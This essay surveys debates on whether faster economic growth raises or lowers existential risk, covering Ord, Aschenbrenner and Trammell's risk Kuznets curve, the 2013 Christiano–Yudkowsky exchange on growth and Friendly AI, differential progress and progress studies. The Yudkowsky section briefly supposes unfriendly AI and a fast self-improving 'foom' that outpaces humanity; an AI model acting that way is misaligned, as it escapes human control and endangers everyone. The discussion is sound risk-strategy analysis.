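A permanent increase in speed could matter much more than a single jump. If history ran 1 per cent faster for ever, we would do in 100 years what would have taken 101. If whatever ends the plateau, such as the exhaustion of resources, also came sooner in the same proportion, humanity would go through every stage of its history but spend about 1 per cent less time in each. In the million-year example, the loss would be about 990,000, nearly as much as from adding a percentage point of extinction risk.

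Ord also doubts that many actions speed up history permanently. Farming began independently in at least five parts of the world, so whoever started it first probably only made it start sooner. He is less sure about the industrial revolution, since scholars disagree about whether it would have happened at all if it had not begun as it did.

### Growth that lowers the total risk

In the argument so far, faster progress affects risk only by letting us skip some of it. But growth might also change how much risk we take at each stage. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, consider a world that already has a dangerous technology, so stagnation isn't safe. Faster technological development can lower the risk by bringing protective technologies sooner, and by making society richer and more willing to pay for safety. They find that the growth rate with the lowest total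 risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth increases consumption and lowers total risk.

In the 2024 working paper by Aschenbrenner and Trammell, a society makes larger sacrifices for safety as it grows richer, because giving up a little consumption matters less and the future it could lose is more valuable. Risk may first rise with technology and then fall as society spends more on protection. Aschenbrenner and Trammell call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the economist Simon Kuznets, who proposed that inequality rises and then falls as a country develops. Faster progress brings the safer period closer and shortens the time spent at each level of technology before it.

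Doubling the pace does not guarantee a lower total risk, since it could more than double the yearly risk. A century at 0.2 per cent a year carries a total risk of about 18 per cent, while 50 years at 0.5 per cent a year carries about 22 per cent. A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a forum post about the argument, suspected that it fails if risk peaks high enough. According to the summary of Aschenbrenner's earlier version in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, catastrophe may be unavoidable if a larger economy creates much more risk while further research quickly becomes less productive.

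The economist Chad Jones, who studies the trade-off for artificial intelligence, is more cautious. According to the newsletter article *AI acceleration*, he argues in his paper that even infinite wealth might not justify risking extinction. He would accept more risk if the technology could help people live longer, because the possible gain and loss would then both be years of life.

Ord distinguishes Aschenbrenner's argument from the case for progress he criticises, because it depends on making humanity last longer rather than on reaching better years sooner. Aschenbrenner's argument is also the most serious challenge to Christiano's estimate. In the million-year example, if faster growth lowered the total risk by even a tenth of a percentage point, it would be worth 100,000, a thousand times as much as the extra plateau year.

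The wealth effect, however, depends on a society being able to buy safety and choosing well how much to buy. Real governments may spend far less on preventing a global catastrophe than a wise planner would, partly because most of the people they would protect live in other countries or haven't been born. The 2024 version also considers an acceleration that is neutral between sectors, but a boom mainly in dangerous technologies would bring the danger sooner without speeding up the protection.

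## What growth speeds up, and which progress to favour

Economic growth speeds up some things and not others, unlike a general speed-up, which brings everything forward together. If everyone became a little richer, factories would produce more and laboratories would hire more staff, but people would not age faster and volcanoes would not erupt more often. In *The value of prosperity*, Christiano considers a 1 per cent rise in everyone's real income and thinks its main benefit is to speed up the things people are paying for.

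He explained the mechanism a month later in a discussion on LessWrong. Speeding up everything equally is neutral, he wrote, so only differences in how much things speed up matter. Work that people do on purpose, such as manufacturing, teaching and research, speeds up fully. Wars, accidents and the depletion of resources speed up less, because only some of their causes depend on economic activity. Ageing and natural disasters don't speed up at all. The world therefore reaches any given level of development after fewer wars and disasters than it otherwise would.

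Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Suppose an important milestone is 100 years away, the risk of a great war is 0.1 per cent a year, and all deliberate activity becomes 1 per cent faster. The milestone now arrives after 100 ÷ 1.01 = 99.01 years. If the yearly risk of war rises by only half as much as activity, the expected number of wars before the milestone is:

99.01 × 0.001 × 1.005 ≈ 0.0995

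Without the extra growth it would have been 0.1, so the world avoids about one war in every 2,000 such histories. The result depends on how closely the danger keeps pace with growth:

| Rise in the yearly risk when activity rises 1% | Expected events before the milestone |
|---|---|
| None (natural disasters) | 0.0990 |
| 0.5% | 0.0995 |
| 1% | 0.1000 |
| 2% | 0.1010 |

Christiano argued that wars and accidents are likely to lag behind because few people are working to bring either about sooner. Wars come from decisions that are unusually bad for people as a whole, and accidents are cases of people not getting what they want. But he didn't measure the lag, and he acknowledged that some harm is a by-product of productive work. Growth does harm if it makes a danger rise more than one for one, as in the last row.

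In *Taxonomy of change*, Christiano reached a similar conclusion by subtraction. He assumed that everything that happens in a year is ethically neutral in total. If the disasters and lost resources are worth −5, everything else must add up to +5. That +5 covers technology, infrastructure, politics and philosophy together, so one of them could be harmful even though the total is positive.

### The dispute with Yudkowsky

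Christiano was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky (2013) asked in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* whether growth might be bad. "FAI" stands for Friendly AI, an extremely capable AI whose goals are good for humanity.

Yudkowsky grew up believing that economic growth accounts for a huge part of human welfare, and he still believed this for any future of steady progress. But he expected the future to depend on whether Friendly AI was built before unfriendly AI. He thought Friendly AI needed deep theory, in which each insight builds on the one before, while many teams working in parallel could put together unfriendly AI, which would also gain more from computing power. Growth funds more researchers on both sides but leaves fewer years for the work that has to be done in sequence, so he would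 have preferred a deadline of 2055 to one of 2035.

In his post, Yudkowsky asked whether a good person should take or avoid opportunities to promote growth. The question affected him because he had some ideas for making countries richer and felt reluctant to publish them. He did not recommend trying to slow the world economy, which he thought would achieve little and could be risky.

Another participant, Wei Dai, made a related argument using a numerical example. Suppose unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and Friendly AI takes 2,000, and the world does 10 units a year on the first and 1 on the second. In a stagnant economy, unfriendly AI arrives in 100 years. If both efforts grow by 5 per cent a year, it arrives in about 35. In either case, safety researchers have done only 100 of their 2,000 units by then, but growth removes about 65 years in which something else might have changed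 the balance.

Yudkowsky suggested that this something might be the movement of people concerned about such risks, which was growing faster than the economy and would have less time to spread if the wait were shorter. One reader thought this was the strongest argument against growth, but expected greater prosperity to speed up the movement too, though not one for one. Dai and Yudkowsky's argument has the same structure as Christiano's, but it concerns a good thing that lags behind growth rather than bad ones.

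Christiano objected that Yudkowsky's story required five things to be true:

1. The kind of AI we build determines how good the future is.
2. It will arrive quite soon, and the relevant work has already begun.
3. Whether it is friendly depends mainly on having a theory of how an AI's goals stay stable.
4. That theory is hard mainly because its steps must come one after another.
5. A 1 per cent rise in economic activity this year noticeably increases how much of the work people do in parallel.

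He thought none of the five was more than 50 per cent likely to be true, and he put the chance that all five were true at less than 1 per cent. He guessed that, even if they were all true, a year of 1 per cent higher productivity would make the future only 0.002 per cent worse. Multiplying this by the 1 per cent chance gives an expected loss of 0.00002 per cent. He thought the lower risk of war alone would outweigh this by several orders of magnitude.

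Yudkowsky called this an "unpacking fallacy", in which splitting one route to an event into many steps and ignoring the other routes makes the event look improbable. He thought the same method would have made the moon landing look impossible. He considered the second claim irrelevant and merged the third and fourth. He put the odds at between 5 to 1 and 10 to 1 in favour of the first claim, between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1 for the merged claim, and at least 10 to 1 for the last. Together these give a probability of roughly 50 to 66 per cent, more than fifty times Christiano's figure. With Christiano's estimate of the damage, the expected loss would still be only about 0.001 per cent. But Yudkowsky argued that if AI decides the whole future, growth matters only through its effect on AI, and the first thing to establish is whether that effect is good or bad.

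Christiano also doubted that more researchers would make AI less safe. We wouldn't expect engineers to understand a dam less well because more of them were working on it. This comparison is a good answer to the claim that extra researchers do harm, but not to Dai, who worried about the number of years.

### Today's world ten years sooner

Yudkowsky asked whether the world would be better or worse prepared for advanced AI if the century of development from 1913 to 2013 had taken ten fewer years, so that the world had reached its 2013 level in 2003. He thought people who compared the present world with a poorer one were asking the wrong question.

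Christiano answered that a world that fitted the century into 90 years would have been through fewer wars. If wars speed up half as much as everything else, as in the invented example, the faster pace prevents about 5 per cent of them. He added that people would be better educated, because they would get more teaching in a lifetime of the same length. But a theory that had received 20 years of thought would have received only 18.

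The fixed length of human lives may also count against growth. In *Influencing the far future*, an October 2013 essay for 80,000 Hours, Christiano reported that some philanthropists weren't sure growth was good for the long run. If societies improve partly because new generations replace old ones, faster growth leaves less time for this to happen between inventions.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about "foom", the idea that a single AI might improve itself so quickly that it leaves everyone else behind. Christiano thought a very fast, local version unlikely. Even if it happened, he expected better education and public debate to help, perhaps by leading someone to delay switching on a dangerous system. Yudkowsky asked how growth would lead to that choice, since people would face it at the same stage of science with fewer years of thought behind them. He also distrusted Christiano's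 confidence that people would decide sensibly, because the history he had read contained so much "jaw-dropping stupidity", though another reader wondered whether it only looked that way in hindsight.

They agreed to leave foom aside, and the exchange ended soon afterwards, unresolved. Yudkowsky said the debate had made him question his conclusion but not yet reject it. Christiano said he now better understood what Yudkowsky thought was likely. Years later, a reader raised Yudkowsky's and Dai's arguments in a discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. The reader also pointed out that the paper's graphs cover hundreds of years, and that over the first hundred, faster growth seems to increase the risk of extinction. If the decisive period is that short, the safety that wealth eventually brings may come too late.

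### Why he could take both sides

Christiano defended growth in June 2013, and in October 2014 he argued against valuing it for the sake of the far future. He held both positions because he thought its long-run effect was positive but small. He disagreed with Yudkowsky about whether growth does good or harm, and with Karnofsky about how much good it does. Karnofsky argued in GiveWell's *Empowerment and catastrophic risk* that faster development improves our odds of an extremely bright future.

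In an essay for 80,000 Hours, Christiano calls making all of history happen sooner "essentially morally neutral", but he thinks that helping people get what they want is probably good for the future on balance. His reasons are that extinction would be terrible for people alive today and their descendants, and that hardly anyone is trying to make the distant future worse.

These ideas are compatible because growth speeds up some things more than others. Having fewer wars before each new technology changes the order of events. Any lasting benefit comes from that change, and getting the technology earlier adds almost nothing.

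### What Christiano would favour

If the order of events matters most, it makes sense to try to change it directly. In 2014 Christiano judged differential intellectual progress to be about ten times as important as absolute intellectual progress. By "differential" he meant advancing the abilities that solve problems ahead of those that create them. He gave no calculation, so the figure is best read as a considered guess.

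Christiano expected poverty relief to help people for the next 200 years, but saw little reason to think it would improve society in the very long run. The arguments for such an improvement seemed to him more speculative than those for projects aimed at the long-run future. He thought faster AI progress would greatly benefit people alive today, but that understanding where AI was going was probably more important, because it could make a bad outcome less likely. He also ranked better decision-making, and probably greater intelligence, above other productivity gains such as automation.

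Christiano expected work on understanding AI to change the world much less than work on building it. He didn't consider this an objection to favouring work on understanding, because its effects could last, while the large effects of building AI sooner would be temporary.

Christiano favoured progress in decision-making because he expected people to create most of the dangers ahead. A new ability helps only if it lets us solve problems faster than we create them, and he thought that bad outcomes come disproportionately from mistakes. In the 80,000 Hours essay, he mentions the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work on improving forecasts and Robin Hanson's proposal for decision markets, in which people bet on what a policy would achieve. Better judgement also helps people with harmful aims, so the argument depends on Christiano's belief that most people's goals are fairly good.

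Even if the factor of ten is correct, where to give money also depends on how much of each kind of progress a donation buys. If it buys twenty times as much general progress as improvement in direction, general progress is the better purchase. One reader of the 2014 essay thought unusually good opportunities to relieve poverty might make up the difference. Another replied that far fewer people were working on the direction of technology, so good opportunities there were more likely to remain untaken.

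Christiano's views on science seem to have shifted between the two discussions. In 2013, Yudkowsky asked him what potentially helpful things growth speeds up, and he listed education, governance, charity, philosophy, "all of the social sciences" and "all of the hard sciences". Under the 2014 essay, a commenter who is almost certainly Christiano, since he is answering a question addressed to Christiano by name, guesses that on average the social sciences are a net benefit to differential progress and the hard sciences are a net harm. He gives most of the credit for better institutions to people who work inside organisations and try to run them well, with economists and other social scientists a distant second.

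The two statements can both be true. Suppose a year's progress is worth +3 in the social sciences alone and −1 in the hard sciences alone. Growth that advances both by a year is worth +2, but someone choosing between them should avoid advancing the hard sciences. Still, if one of the largest items on the 2013 list does harm, the list is a weaker defence of growth than it looks.

### Can anyone steer?

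The reader who worried about asteroids and aliens pointed out that people have sped up progress but never seem to have steered it, and couldn't see how we would know that a new direction was better. A small, dependable benefit may be better than a large one that nobody knows how to get.

Christiano replied that work on institutions, human cognition and decision-making had succeeded before, and that there was more to do. He also argued that the case for this work doesn't depend on a theory of the distant future, because if there is some chance of a catastrophe soon, better decisions are worth having just to help us deal with it.

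He also suggested saving the money. If the yearly risk later rises from 0.01 to 0.1 per cent, a year of progress will be worth ten times as much, and the savings will have earned interest in the meantime. So even someone who cares only about speeding up progress might do better to wait. The reader accepted this but thought there were better ways than saving to have resources ready. The argument for saving shows only that spending money on faster progress is a poor choice now. It doesn't show that anyone can influence the direction of progress.

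The reader was still unsure what improving institutions would mean in practice. Someone else suggested that in 1800 or 1900 it might have meant working for international cooperation, or for better government and legal systems. This person admitted that easy, concrete examples are hard to find, because people tend to do the easy things anyway.

In another exchange under the essay, a reader narrowed the objection by observing that speeding up one technology is itself a way of changing direction. If we can pay for more vaccine research, and so have vaccines before some new disease appears, we already know how to change direction in that sense. Choosing which fields to speed up is harder, and Christiano offered mostly guesses about that, as with the hard sciences.

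### Progress studies

A few years after the essay appeared, a movement called progress studies formed around the belief that progress is precious and may be slowing down. Max Daniel's *Progress studies vs. longtermist EA* (2021) compares it with the part of effective altruism that focuses on the far future. Both groups think the Industrial Revolution did enormous good. The progress movement worries most about stagnation, while these effective altruists worry more about catastrophes from new technology and want differential progress to prevent them.

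Jason Crawford, who writes the blog The Roots of Progress, found the comparison fair. He sympathised with differential progress in principle but didn't know what it would involve in practice, much like Christiano's reader seven years earlier. He also doubted that slowing down would make us safer. His disagreement was partly about values, since he cared more about actual people than about those who might one day exist.

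Crawford also thought it misleading to describe faster growth as arriving a few hundred years early, because the growth rate itself changes. Daniel replied that this depends on how long civilisation lasts. Over 500 years, an economy growing at 3 per cent a year doubles about 21 times and one growing at 2 per cent doubles about 14 times, so the first ends up roughly 100 times as large. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, both economies reach their physical limits early on, and the difference hardly matters.

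The economist Tyler Cowen, a leading figure in progress studies, has guessed, half seriously, that advanced civilisation will last another 600 to 800 years. If so, there may be almost no time left after growth levels off. Christiano had already accepted that progress might be what matters most for people living over the next 500 years, so he and Cowen may disagree more about how long humanity will survive than about growth.

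The two movements have since found some common ground, including an interest in steering science and technology, according to Asterisk's *The EA Progress Studies War Is Here and It's a Constructive Dialogue*, a conversation between Crawford and Clara Collier. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Differential progress* lists Christiano's essay as further reading, and people still use the essay in arguments about AI. When John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, suggested to Dario Amodei of Anthropic that the big risk might be too little AI too late, one reader replied by quoting the essay's passage about the plateau, including its mistaken figure for growth per atom.

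Christiano later argued that some progress in AI could make its development less abrupt. If people neglect an obvious way to improve language models, the unused improvements pile up like "dry tinder", and someone will make them all in a rush once the rewards are high enough. Making them earlier would slow progress later. A LessWrong comment making the same argument gives an example. Suppose research brings today's AI forward by a year but dangerous AI forward by only six months, because the later stages then go more slowly. The world loses a year now and gets half a year back near the end, when safety researchers know much more about the systems. If time near the end is worth twice as much as time now, the two effects cancel out.
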